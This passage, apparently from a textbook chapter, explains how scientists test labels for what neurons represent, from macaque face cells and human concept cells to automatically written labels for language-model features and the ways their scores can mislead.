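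A few stimuli can be decisive if the rival descriptions make different predictions about them. Suppose one description predicts activity on 80 percent of a set of stimuli and the other predicts activity on 10 percent. If the unit is active on seven out of ten, that result is about 23,000 times as likely under the first description (0.8⁷ × 0.2³ divided by 0.1⁷ × 0.9³). If both descriptions had predicted 80 percent, the ratio would be 1 regardless of the result. A result can also count against both descriptions. Activity on exactly four out of ten stimuli would occur about once in 180 tries under the first description and once in 90 under the second, so the researcher should look for a third.

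### Faces, or places where a face should be

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about what *face cells* in monkeys represent. These neurons respond more to faces than to other objects, and many of them lie in clusters called face patches in the inferotemporal cortex, a region of the temporal lobe important for recognising objects. Several labels besides the obvious one, "face", fit most of the same recordings.

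In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020) recorded from two macaques to test whether the cells respond to faces or to places where a face should be. When the pictures showed single objects, sites in the middle face patch responded roughly four times as strongly to faces as to non-faces, and only weakly to bodies. They then showed large photographs of whole scenes and moved them between trials, so that different parts of each scene fell on the small area of the visual field that activated the cells.

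In some photographs, a mask, a paper bag or another object covered the person's face. The cells still responded more to the covered face than to the rest of the scene. This difference appeared after 119 milliseconds in one monkey and 139 in the other, compared with 92 and 97 for visible faces.

The team edited some pictures to show the same object twice, once on top of a body and once elsewhere. The object on the body produced a stronger response, although there was no face in either place. This is clearer evidence against the label than the responses to covered faces, which a defender could call correct because a covered face is still a face. Adding a body below a real face made no difference. The team also rotated headless bodies to eight orientations, and the response was strongest when the place for the missing head fell on the activating area, so the cells were not just responding to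 any body below that area.

These results support the description "a face, or a place where a body implies one", but imperfectly. The cells also responded to the feet of headless bodies, which suggests "the end of a body" as another candidate. Arcaro and colleagues averaged the sites in each patch to reduce noise, so their description is better supported for the patch than for any one cell.

### Faces, or features that faces have

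Face cells might instead respond to general visual features that are common in faces but also occur elsewhere. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (*The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, 2023) recorded responses in and around macaque face patches to hundreds of objects that were not faces. The cells responded to some of these objects more than others, and the pattern predicted how strongly each cell preferred faces. A simple face detector would respond to all non-faces alike, so the result supports a description in terms of general features. Colour and simple shape did not explain the pattern, so "round" or "pink" would be the wrong label.

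A defender of "face" could reply that the objects that evoked the strongest responses were the ones that looked most like faces. Illusory faces can test this. People readily see a face in an electrical socket or a piece of burnt toast, an effect called *pareidolia* that depends on two eye-like parts sitting above a mouth-like one. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) showed eight macaques 100 pictures of illusory faces and 100 pictures of the same kinds of object without one. Face-selective sites responded more to the illusory faces, as both "face-like arrangement" and "face-like parts" would predict.

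To separate the two, the researchers cut each picture into quarters and shuffled them, which kept the parts but destroyed the arrangement. Volunteers rated how easily they could see a face in 34 of the pictures, on a scale from 0 to 10, and shuffling reduced the average rating from 7.2 to 1.8. The researchers then compared people and cells using *d′*, the difference between the average responses to illusory faces and to the matching objects, in standard deviations. Shuffling left 15 percent of the original *d′* for people who said they had never mentally rearranged the pieces, compared with 37 percent for cells in the central part of the inferotemporal cortex and 57 percent for cells further forward.

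The result was clearer when the quarters containing the "eyes" were shown one at a time. They preserved 75 percent of the cells' preference in the central area and 78 percent further forward, but only about 16 percent of the difference in human ratings. On their own, these pieces were just parts of objects, such as the holes in a belt. How face-like people found an illusory face also explained only 0 to 2 percent of the variation in the cells' responses, on average.

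The study supports "eye-like parts and similar features" over "face-like arrangement" as a description of what drives the response to illusory faces. Arrangement may still have some effect, because in the central area shuffling reduced the preference more in face-selective sites than in others. Further forward, shuffling affected both groups about equally.

A program can also generate stimuli that separate these descriptions. *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (2022) used images evolved to produce strong responses from face neurons. People judged these images clearly different from real faces and rated them low for "faceness", despite the high activity they produced. On natural pictures, faceness and activity had risen together, so a researcher with only those pictures would have had good reason to choose the label "face".

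Recordings from people are harder to reconcile with this account. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* analysed 2,695 recording contacts in 44 people and found 773 that responded selectively: 591 to human faces only, 20 to face-like objects only and 162 to both. These figures are a reason not to assume that human and macaque face cells are alike. They don't show that human face cells lack the feature tuning found in macaques, because each contact picks up the activity of many cells and a weak preference for face-like objects could have fallen below the statistical threshold.

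### Preferred axes

Some researchers describe face cells without naming a category at all. They give each picture a list of numbers for its visual features, so that it becomes a point in a space, and look for the direction in which the cell's response increases fastest. This direction is the cell's *preferred axis*. In the simplest version, the response is

*r* = **c** · **f**

where **f** is the list of features and **c** is the axis.

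Suppose there were only two features, roundness and fine detail, and that a cell's firing rate rose by 3 spikes per second for each unit of roundness and fell by 2 for each unit of detail. Its axis would be (3, −2). If one picture had 2 more units of roundness and 3 more of detail than another, the changes would cancel (3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0). Two pictures that look quite different can therefore produce the same response.

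Chang and Tsao used this prediction in their 2017 study of face cells. Their abstract, quoted in Inverse's *The Surprisingly Simple Way Your Brain Recognizes Faces*, states that each cell's firing rate is proportional to a face's position along one axis. To test this, they engineered very different faces that should produce the same response in a given cell, and the cell responded to them alike. A cell that represented one individual should have responded to them differently. The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces* adds that the team could reconstruct the faces a monkey saw from the activity of 205 neurons. These results count against labelling such a cell with a person's name, at least for people the monkey doesn't know, but they don't show whether the same axis describes the cell's responses to other objects.

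### A description that changes after 100 milliseconds

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested that directly. In three macaques, they recorded from two face patches, one in the middle of the inferotemporal cortex (ML) and one further forward (AM). The main experiment used 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, each shown for 150 milliseconds. They ran the pictures through AlexNet, the image classifier described earlier, and summarised its activations as 60 numbers per picture. They then fitted two axes for each cell, one to its responses to faces and one to its responses to objects, and tested both on pictures not used for fitting.

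If a single description covered both faces and objects, a cell's face axis and object axis should match. Across 151 cells in ML, they were nearly unrelated. In the two directions along which the pictures varied most, the correlations between the cells' face weights and object weights were 0.16 and −0.07. The object axes mostly pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, while the face axes pointed in many directions. Neither axis predicted the responses to the other set of pictures.

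A poor match could also arise because an axis fitted to one kind of picture is unreliable for another. To check, the team repeated the analysis on artificial units from AlexNet, each of which has a single axis by construction. The face and object axes of these units correlated, so this problem can't explain the difference in the monkeys' cells.

The researchers found the explanation when they refitted the axes in 20-millisecond steps. The face and object axes agreed between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The object axis then stayed much the same, but the face axis turned away from it, clearly reversing in the two main directions in 62 percent of the ML cells. The same happened slightly later in 57 percent of the AM cells. A face with more of the features that distinguish faces from objects produced a stronger response at first, but a weaker one after the reversal.

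The cells also began to respond to new differences between faces. One cell's responses now varied along a range from faces with close-set eyes and a sharp chin to faces with wide-set eyes and a round chin. The team reconstructed the faces from the recordings to find out whether this change helped to tell faces apart. Early responses gave better reconstructions when the team used only a few cells, and late responses gave better ones when it used many. A decoder trained on early responses failed completely on late ones.

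Shi and colleagues conclude that the cells first help to detect a face, using features that apply to any object, and then help to tell one face from another. This would explain why some evidence favours general features and other evidence favours a code specific to faces. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), Shahab Bakhtiari, a psychologist who did not take part in the study, also suggested that the two sides had been looking at different moments of one process. Johannes Fahrenfort, another psychologist quoted in the article, doubted that the switch is necessarily from detection to discrimination, and thought it might reflect a change in perceptual organisation or conscious experience. The better reconstructions support the discrimination account, but they don't exclude Fahrenfort's alternatives.

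The switch also distinguishes faces from other objects that firing rate alone can confuse with them. Animal bodies without faces produced a stronger average response than some faces, but only the faces triggered the switch. Some degraded faces triggered it despite a weak response. In a test on single images, the effect was strong for human and monkey faces, variable for dog faces and weaker for illusory faces. "A place where a face should be" may therefore describe when these cells fire strongly, while "face" better describes when their tuning changes. Doris Tsao, one of the researchers, predicts that the switch will occur whenever the viewer sees an object as a face.

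All of this makes the choice of time window important. Consider an invented cell with these firing rates, in spikes per second:

| Time after the picture appears | Typical face | Unusual face |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 ms | 40 | 20 |
| 120–140 ms | 10 | 30 |
| Average of the two | 25 | 25 |

Anyone who averaged the two windows would conclude that the cell doesn't distinguish these faces, although it does in each. Arcaro's and Sharma's teams both averaged over 150 milliseconds, so their results could combine early and late tuning. The label also depends on which pictures are shown. A researcher who showed only objects might label the cell "face-like features", while one who showed only faces and read the late response might label it "unusual faces".

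The percentages cover only 151 ML cells, selected from 563 recorded units because they preferred faces and both axes could partly predict their responses. But the researchers found similar but weaker changes in many neurons outside the face patches, and a different network's features gave similar results for faces.

### Particular people, or people who look alike

The same question arises for the human neurons that seem to respond to particular people. Some respond to several people who are connected in memory, such as Bill and Hillary Clinton, which supports describing these neurons in terms of concepts. But people who have something in common often look alike too, so the neurons may be responding to facial features. To separate these explanations, Cao, Wang and colleagues showed patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each, while recording from the amygdala and hippocampus (*Feature-based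 encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, 2025). Of 1,577 neurons that fired often enough to analyse, 155 preferred particular celebrities. Among these, 53 responded to one person and 102 to several.

The team placed the photographs on a two-dimensional map using a network trained to recognise faces, so that similar-looking faces were close together. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the people who activated the neuron lay within one region of the map. This is *region coding*, in which a neuron responds to faces inside a patch of the space, unlike axis coding, in which the response keeps rising in one direction. The count of 42 is somewhat inflated, because the team made maps from several layers of the network and no single layer gave more than 30 such neurons.

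The patients also rated how closely each pair of celebrities was related and how similar they looked. The two ratings had an average correlation of 0.40, so the two descriptions often led to the same prediction. Of the 62 neurons that the team classified by both measures, visual similarity alone accounted for 16, conceptual association alone for six, both for 21, and neither for 19.

Strangers' faces are a better test, because a patient has no memories that could link them. The researchers showed patients 144 unfamiliar faces while recording from some of the same neurons. For 26 neurons, some of the new faces fell inside the region identified from the celebrity photographs, and those faces produced a stronger response on average than faces outside it. The effect was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, but the description "people connected in memory" would not predict it.

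Defenders of concept cells can point to the six neurons that only conceptual association explained and to the 53 that responded to one person. Cao and colleagues say that the two kinds of coding are not mutually exclusive, and suggest that one leads to the other. Their feature neurons responded after about 264 milliseconds, compared with 387 for neurons that linked people by concept and 438 for those that responded to one person. *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* (Wang, Brunner and colleagues, 2026) also reports evidence of coding by meaning in this part of the brain. About 11 percent of the responsive recording channels had activity patterns that matched the meanings of pictures, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance.

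The 53 neurons are weaker evidence than they seem. Ten photographs of one celebrity lie close together on the map, so a neuron for that person and a neuron for a small region around those photographs would respond the same way. Testing the neuron with a stranger who looks like the celebrity, or with the celebrity's written name, could show which description is right. In the 2005 recordings by Quian Quiroga and colleagues, eight units responded both to pictures of a person or thing and to its written name, which a region of a map of faces cannot explain.

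### "Deception", fiction or legal language

Text features need the same treatment. Suppose the passages that most strongly activate a feature all come from courtroom novels in which a witness lies. The labels "deception", "fiction about lying" and "legal language" all fit these passages. To choose between them, a researcher could collect 20 passages of each kind listed below, all of similar length, and count how many activate the feature above a threshold fixed in advance. The results below are invented.

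| Kind of passage | "Deception" predicts | "Fiction about lying" predicts | "Legal language" predicts | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails in which a seller hides a known fault from a buyer | active | inactive | inactive | 2 of 20 |
| Stories whose characters debate whether lying is ever right | inactive | active | inactive | 17 of 20 |
| Leases and contracts | inactive | inactive | active | 1 of 20 |
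| Transcripts of real trials in which a witness gives a false alibi | active | inactive | active | 3 of 20 |
| Fairy tales in which one animal tricks another | active | active | inactive | 18 of 20 |

The researcher should also decide beforehand where in the passage to measure the activation. A feature may be active at the false statement but inactive by the end, much as a face cell's response depends on the time window.

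"Deception" predicts the wrong results for the emails, the stories that debate lying and the trial transcripts, and "legal language" predicts the right result only for the emails. "Fiction about lying" predicts all five results well, but so does "fiction", which was not on the list. Testing the unit on twenty stories in which nobody lies or talks about lying would distinguish between those two descriptions.

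## Testing a written label on new text

Collecting twenty passages of each kind by hand is too slow for millions of features, so language models now write and test the labels. One model writes a label for each feature, and another uses the label to predict the feature's activations on other text. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score.

### How automatic labelling works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model. It has four steps:

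1. Run a large collection of text through the model and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the passages with the strongest activations and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 the description without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation at each token of some held-out passages.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

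The result is a *simulation score*, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for a useless label. OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

Newer pipelines mostly label sparse autoencoder features, and they often give the scoring model an easier task. In *detection*, the model predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model classifies whether they fit the label.

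The sampling plan in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of current practice. The researchers took 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each of four sources: the Pile and C4 (two general text collections), Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub. To get about 250 active features in each of two language models, they used 300 candidate features for Pythia-160M and 2,000 for Apertus-8B, whose features were active less often. Google's Gemini Flash wrote and scored the labels.

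Each source supplied only 320,000 tokens, so the results mostly concern features that are active fairly often.

### Labels that depend on the text

The choice of text can determine the label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked the sentences in four collections by how strongly they activated neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer site, were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events on particular dates, such as a band's new record contract. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Researchers who each used a different one of these three collections could have confidently written unrelated labels for the same neuron.

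Two people looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most activated each of various neurons, in each of four text collections. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of these sets, compared with 14 percent of sets drawn at random. But each neuron had, on average, 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar content lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be similar, whether or not the direction represents anything. The researchers found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons.

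Van der Ben and colleagues found that scores can be as unstable as labels. They repeated their pipeline several times, changing one choice at a time, and measured how well each feature kept its score. Their measure, the *intraclass correlation*, is

variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

where the variance within features is how much the same feature's score changes from run to run. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score. A value near 0 means that a feature's score in one run is no guide to its score in the next.

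| What changed between runs | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random choice of activating passages | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a label made little difference, but choosing new passages from the same collection changed the scores almost completely. Low agreement between draws of passages can also arise when all the features are about equally good, because small errors then outweigh the differences between them. Either way, the scores are a poor basis for picking out particular features. The top ten features by simulation or detection score in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance.

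The choice of text collection can reasonably affect the results, since a feature may respond to one thing in prose and another in code. But that doesn't explain why the simulation rankings also differed between the Pile and C4, which contain similar text.

Average scores were much steadier than individual features' scores. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four collections. An average over hundreds of features can be fairly reliable even though one feature's score from one draw is weak evidence about that feature. Even a high average needs to be compared with a baseline, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that partly random autoencoders remain competitive with trained ones on standard measures.

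### High scores for inaccurate labels

A label can have a high simulation score and still be wrong in many cases. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. To look for text that fit a label but didn't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence. To look for text that activated the neuron but didn't fit the label, they searched a large collection for activating text and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit.

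The average hit rate was 64 percent and the average precision was 50 percent. (The paper calls the first "precision" and the second "recall".) The mean F1 was 0.56. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, labelled "color-related words", missed "magenta" and responded to a sentence about someone opening a bakery. The original scores didn't help to identify the better labels. Their correlation with F1 was −0.1, although a strong correlation would be hard to find when all the scores lie between 0.8 and 1.

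Huang and colleagues attribute the high scores to the choice of test passages. Each test used only five passages with top activations and five random ones, and five random passages are rarely enough to show that a label is too broad. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". On equal numbers of both years, the label's hit rate is 50 percent. But if one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is only 0.05 percent.

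Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, report that automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features tend to be too broad. They search for sentences that don't activate a feature but closely resemble ones that do, and find that these are better at refuting a wrong label. For example, if a feature responds only to football but is labelled "sport", a passage about tennis would expose the mistake.

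### One label for many features

A label can describe a feature correctly without distinguishing it from other features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 hand-labelled features from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82 percent of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features in 18 layers. McCann calls this sharing of labels *descriptive collision*.

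Identifying one of 722 equally likely features takes 9.50 bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, leaving 2.85 bits, which is equivalent to a choice among about seven features. The researchers who wrote the labels often knew more than the labels show. Their notes on the "plural nouns" features mention one that is active in algebra and another in several languages.

The sample probably exaggerates how common collisions are, because many of its labels concern singular and plural words, so the features come largely from one small area of grammar. McCann expects collisions to be even more common among machine-written labels, but hasn't measured this. Machine-written labels might vary more in wording but be no more useful for telling features apart.

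Detection scores can't reveal the problem. If two features are active on the same test passages and have the same label, they get the same score. McCann therefore proposes a *discrimination score*:

1. Find the features whose activations overlap most with those of the feature under test.
2. For each of these neighbours, choose pairs of passages. One passage activates only the feature under test, and the other activates only the neighbour.
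3. Give the scoring model the label and record how often it rates the right passage as the better fit.

A label that describes both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the procedure takes about 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. McCann's less computationally intensive alternative divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This is too crude. If a hundred features shared the label "plural nouns", changing one of those labels to "nouns in the plural" would raise its score a hundredfold without adding any information about the feature.

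How much a collision matters depends on the claim. "This feature responds to plural nouns" can be true of all 101 features. But "the model uses the plural-nouns feature to choose the verb" leaves unclear which of them the model uses, so such a claim should also give the feature's number and layer.

### Features that miss obvious examples

Some features stay inactive on text that plainly contains the concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to respond to words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was inactive on the word "short", although the model can spell it. A different feature, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, was active instead.

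The researchers tested whether the second feature had taken over the first one's role by asking the model for the word's first letter and setting features to zero one at a time. Removing the "short" feature affected the answer far more than removing any other. Removing it made little difference once they had taken out the part of its direction that carried information about the initial S. They call this *absorption* because the narrower feature has taken over part of the broader one's role.

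The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose an autoencoder must rebuild the activations for "short" from two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for the initial S and one for the word itself. If a separate feature supplies each direction with an activation of 1, the penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so a single feature of length 1 pointing along it needs an activation of only about 1.41, and the penalty falls in proportion. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that also represents the first letter, and a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on "short".

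Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, an autoencoder learned each one perfectly. When they changed the data so that the second concept occurred only alongside the first, the feature for the first concept stopped responding whenever the second was present. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in autoencoders that had more features or fewer features active at once.

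Absorption differs from *feature splitting*, in which one broad feature in a small autoencoder becomes several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. For example, the team found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l. Splitting is easier to deal with because each narrower feature has a clear description. With absorption, the label "starts with S" looks right until someone tests a word that starts with S but doesn't activate the feature.

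Absorption may be one reason why hit rates fall as autoencoders grow. Tian and colleagues found average hit rates of 92 to 94 percent for autoencoders with 65,000 features, and 85 to 87 percent for those with a million. A feature's top passages can't show these misses, because they include only text that activated the feature.

A low hit rate can also mean that the label is wrong. Tian and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by basing their new passages on a feature's own examples instead of a label. When they also included an automatically generated label in early trials, the new passages activated the feature less often, apparently because some labels were too general or imprecise. If a feature responds to passages modelled on its examples but not to passages written from its label, the label is probably at fault. If it responds to neither, the feature itself probably has gaps.

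### Scoring well without reading the label

The way researchers build a test can also make its scores misleading. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for simple rules that could pass existing tests while ignoring both the label and the words of the passage. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 features of GPT-2 small, taken from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels.

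In these runs, passages that activated the feature usually had fewer marked tokens than passages that didn't. The program that built the test marked a token in an activating passage only if its activation was at least 30 percent of the passage's peak. In each inactive passage, it marked as many tokens as had any activation in the average activating passage. Suppose every activating passage has four active tokens, with activations of 10, 4, 2 and 1. Only two tokens reach 30 percent of the peak, so each activating passage has two marks, while each inactive passage has four.

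Chen's simplest rule classifies a passage as inactive if it has the number of marks used for inactive passages, and as active otherwise. The table compares it with other rules and with the language models that originally scored the labels. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of active passages classified correctly and the share of inactive passages classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

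| How the answer was chosen | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| A language model read the label | 0.838 |
| Number of marks, given the number used for inactive passages | 0.969 |
| Number of marks, without that information | 0.905 |
| Whether the middle token had a mark | 0.979 |

Chen chose the second counting rule after seeing the data, but it scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with a version of the original software, which also reproduced the stored order of the passages.

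The scoring models did not necessarily use the shortcut. Chen removed the clues by giving inactive passages the same patterns of marks as active ones. The counting rule's score then fell to 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original models, barely changed. Another original model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have been affected by the marks' position. It accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, although those passages might have been harder to judge.

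Simulation scores have a similar weakness when the test mixes top passages with random ones. For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the actual activations. Predictions based only on each passage's average activation would have a correlation of 0.288. A simulator can therefore get much of its score by distinguishing top passages from random ones, even if it can't identify which word activates the neuron.

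To show that a label can still matter without these clues, Chen cut passages from ordinary text so that the peak could fall anywhere. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set answers, achieved a correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with labels from other features. Chen recommends treating a score as evidence for a label only if it beats the best rule that ignores the label and swapping in the wrong label removes that advantage. His results are mainly a reason to distrust the size of the scores, since he didn't find that published rankings of features were wrong.

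### Descriptions that are useful but false

A newer method, *natural language autoencoders*, introduced by researchers at Anthropic in 2026, scores a description by how accurately a model can reconstruct the original activations from it. One copy of a language model, the verbalizer, receives the full list of activations at one layer and one token and writes a short description. A second copy, the reconstructor, predicts the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions.

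Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that accurate reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activations, not that the description is true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a storm at sea" for text about tax law and "a village wedding" for text about football. A reconstructor trained on these pairs could rebuild both sets of activations, although both descriptions would be false.

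To prevent private codes like this, the developers first trained the verbalizer on Claude-written summaries of the preceding text, then penalised it for moving too far from that style. This makes an arbitrary code less likely, but doesn't guarantee that every statement in a description is true. In the Claude models tested, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. This percentage measures how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals, not how many of the statements are correct.

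Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions can be wrong, and looks for recurring themes it can confirm by other methods. Šekrst and Geld accept that some of this evidence is useful, but question how much it shows. For example, the descriptions suggested that a model believed it was being tested. Making prompts more or less realistic changed these descriptions as expected, but they would also have changed if the activations tracked only how artificial the prompts looked.

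Their argument is persuasive as a criticism of reconstruction alone. Labels for single features are easier to check, because each label applies to many passages and a researcher can test it on new ones. This is true even when a model writes the label without seeing any passages. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write labels from a feature's direction. With the most training data, its labels agreed with strictly selected Neuronpedia labels for 56 percent of a broad sample of features. Since those reference labels came from top passages, agreement doesn't show that a label is correct. Testing the new labels on passages would provide better evidence, and none of those passages would have influenced the wording.

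### A better test

A stronger test combines the remedies for these problems:

1. Divide the text by document into one part for writing the label and another for testing it. Splitting by passage could put the same names and phrases in both parts.
2. Show the labelling model passages from all levels of activation, along with similar passages that don't activate the feature.
3. Fix the threshold for "active" before testing.
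4. Have a model that hasn't seen the feature's examples write new passages from the label alone. The share that activates the feature estimates the hit rate.
5. Write hard negatives for the label.
6. Take a random sample of activating passages from the test text and have someone judge which ones fit the label, without seeing the activations. Mix in inactive passages so that the judge can't assume the feature is active. The share of activating passages that fit estimates precision.
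7. Repeat the test on kinds of text that played no part in writing the label.
8. Use the errors to revise the label, and test the revision on new passages.

A study of image features supports including inactive examples in the second step. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, showed a model pairs of similar pictures and asked which one activated a feature more. On bird photographs, for one of the two image models tested, the answers were right 62.8 percent of the time when the model was given a written label and 66.3 percent when it was given the pictures that activated the feature most. Adding pictures with low activations raised this to 73.0 percent. The improvement was smaller on ImageNet, which covers more varied objects, from 74.7 to 76.9 percent. The study didn't test whether pictures with low activations also lead to better written labels, but they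 should help a labelling model for the same reason.

Hard negatives should include words and phrases that often accompany the concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, warn that features selected for "reasoning" may respond mainly to such words and phrases. They test this by inserting tokens into text and using a language model to help find counterexamples.

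In early work at OpenAI, GPT-4 was already improving its scores by generating possible counterexamples and using the activations to rewrite labels. OpenAI also warned that a high-scoring label might fail on unfamiliar text because it might describe only a correlation.

#### One label from start to finish

The feature and counts in this example are invented. A model labelled the feature "apologies" after reading emails, stories and forum posts.

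| New passages | "Apologies" predicts | Active on |
|---|---|---|
| Apologies written from the label alone | active | 38 of 60 |
| Condolences | inactive | 17 of 20 |
| Demands for an apology | inactive | 3 of 20 |
| Descriptions such as "a sorry sight" | inactive | 1 of 20 |

The hit rate is 63 percent. In a random sample of 50 activating passages from the test text, 34 contain an apology, so precision is 68 percent. Twelve of the other 16 are condolences, which also activated the feature in the table, so the label is too narrow in excluding them.

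The misses have a different cause. Of the 22 apologies that failed to activate the feature, 18 open with the word "Sorry". The researcher has a model write 40 more apologies, showing it the feature's own examples but not the label. The feature is active on 19 of the 20 that open some other way, but on only 3 of the 20 that open with "Sorry". Because the gap is in the feature, a better label can describe it but can't remove it. Another feature is active on "Sorry" at the start of a passage, which suggests absorption, but confirming this would take an experiment like the one on "short".

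The researcher changes the label to "regret expressed to another person, including condolences, unless the passage opens with 'Sorry'" and then tests it using only new passages.

| New passages | Revised label predicts | Active on |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of regret written from the revised label alone | active | 53 of 60 |
| Apologies that open with "Sorry" | inactive | 2 of 20 |
| Demands for an apology | inactive | 2 of 20 |
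| Private regrets, such as a diary entry about selling a car | inactive | 3 of 20 |
| Apologies and condolences in parliamentary debates | active | 25 of 30 |
| Apologies and condolences in letters from the 1800s | active | 11 of 30 |

The hit rate has risen to 88 percent. In a new random sample of 50 activating passages, 46 fit the revised label, so the 95 percent confidence interval for precision is about 81 to 98 percent.

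Next, the researcher checks whether the label itself helps to predict activations. A scoring model classifies 100 active and 100 inactive passages. Its balanced accuracy is 0.88 with the revised label and 0.52 with a label from another feature. The best rule that ignores the label, which calls longer passages active, scores 0.58. The researcher also tests the label against the closest neighbouring feature, which responds to polite refusals. Using the label, the model picks the right passage in 31 of 40 pairs, so the label usually distinguishes the two features.

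The revised label still doesn't fit most of the old letters, since the feature was active on barely a third of them. The researcher should either limit the label to modern English prose or find out how the letters differ and revise the label again.

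## Testing claims of invariance

Whether the old letters count against the label of the invented "apologies" feature depends on what the label was meant to cover. A claim of invariance has to specify what can change without affecting the unit, such as the wording, language, viewpoint or surrounding story, and what must stay fixed.

Which changes to the input are appropriate for testing a feature depends on its label. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a grammatical contrast should survive a change of vocabulary, while a feature for a particular word need not survive replacement of that word with a synonym. For example, a plural feature should still respond when "houses" replaces "cats", but the same swap is not a fair test of a cat feature.

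### Two tests that need each other

To test whether a unit represents a concept, researchers can change the input's surface features while keeping the concept, and the unit should stay active. They can also change the concept while keeping the surface features as similar as possible, and the unit should become inactive. Suppose a researcher has labelled three units "Marie Curie" because each responded to the same well-known photograph of her.

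| New stimuli | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie in other photographs, and her name in print and speech | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Other scientists in similar photographs, and their names in the same type and voice | 1 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

On the first row alone, unit B looks slightly better than unit A, and a unit that was active on every stimulus would look even better. The second row shows that unit B responds to famous scientists in general, so its label is too narrow. Unit C's label is too broad, because although the unit does not respond to other scientists, it also does not respond to Curie in any photograph except the original.

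The second test needs hard negatives. With teapots and bicycles instead of other scientists, unit B would have passed.

"Invariant" also has a weak and a strong meaning. A weakly invariant unit stays above its threshold whatever the surface. A strongly invariant unit gives the same response each time, which the invariance formula of Pohl and colleagues requires for a top score. A cell that fires 20 spikes for a person's face, eight for that person's name and one for anything else is only weakly invariant, because the spike count still shows whether the patient saw the face or read the name.

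### Names, voices and smells

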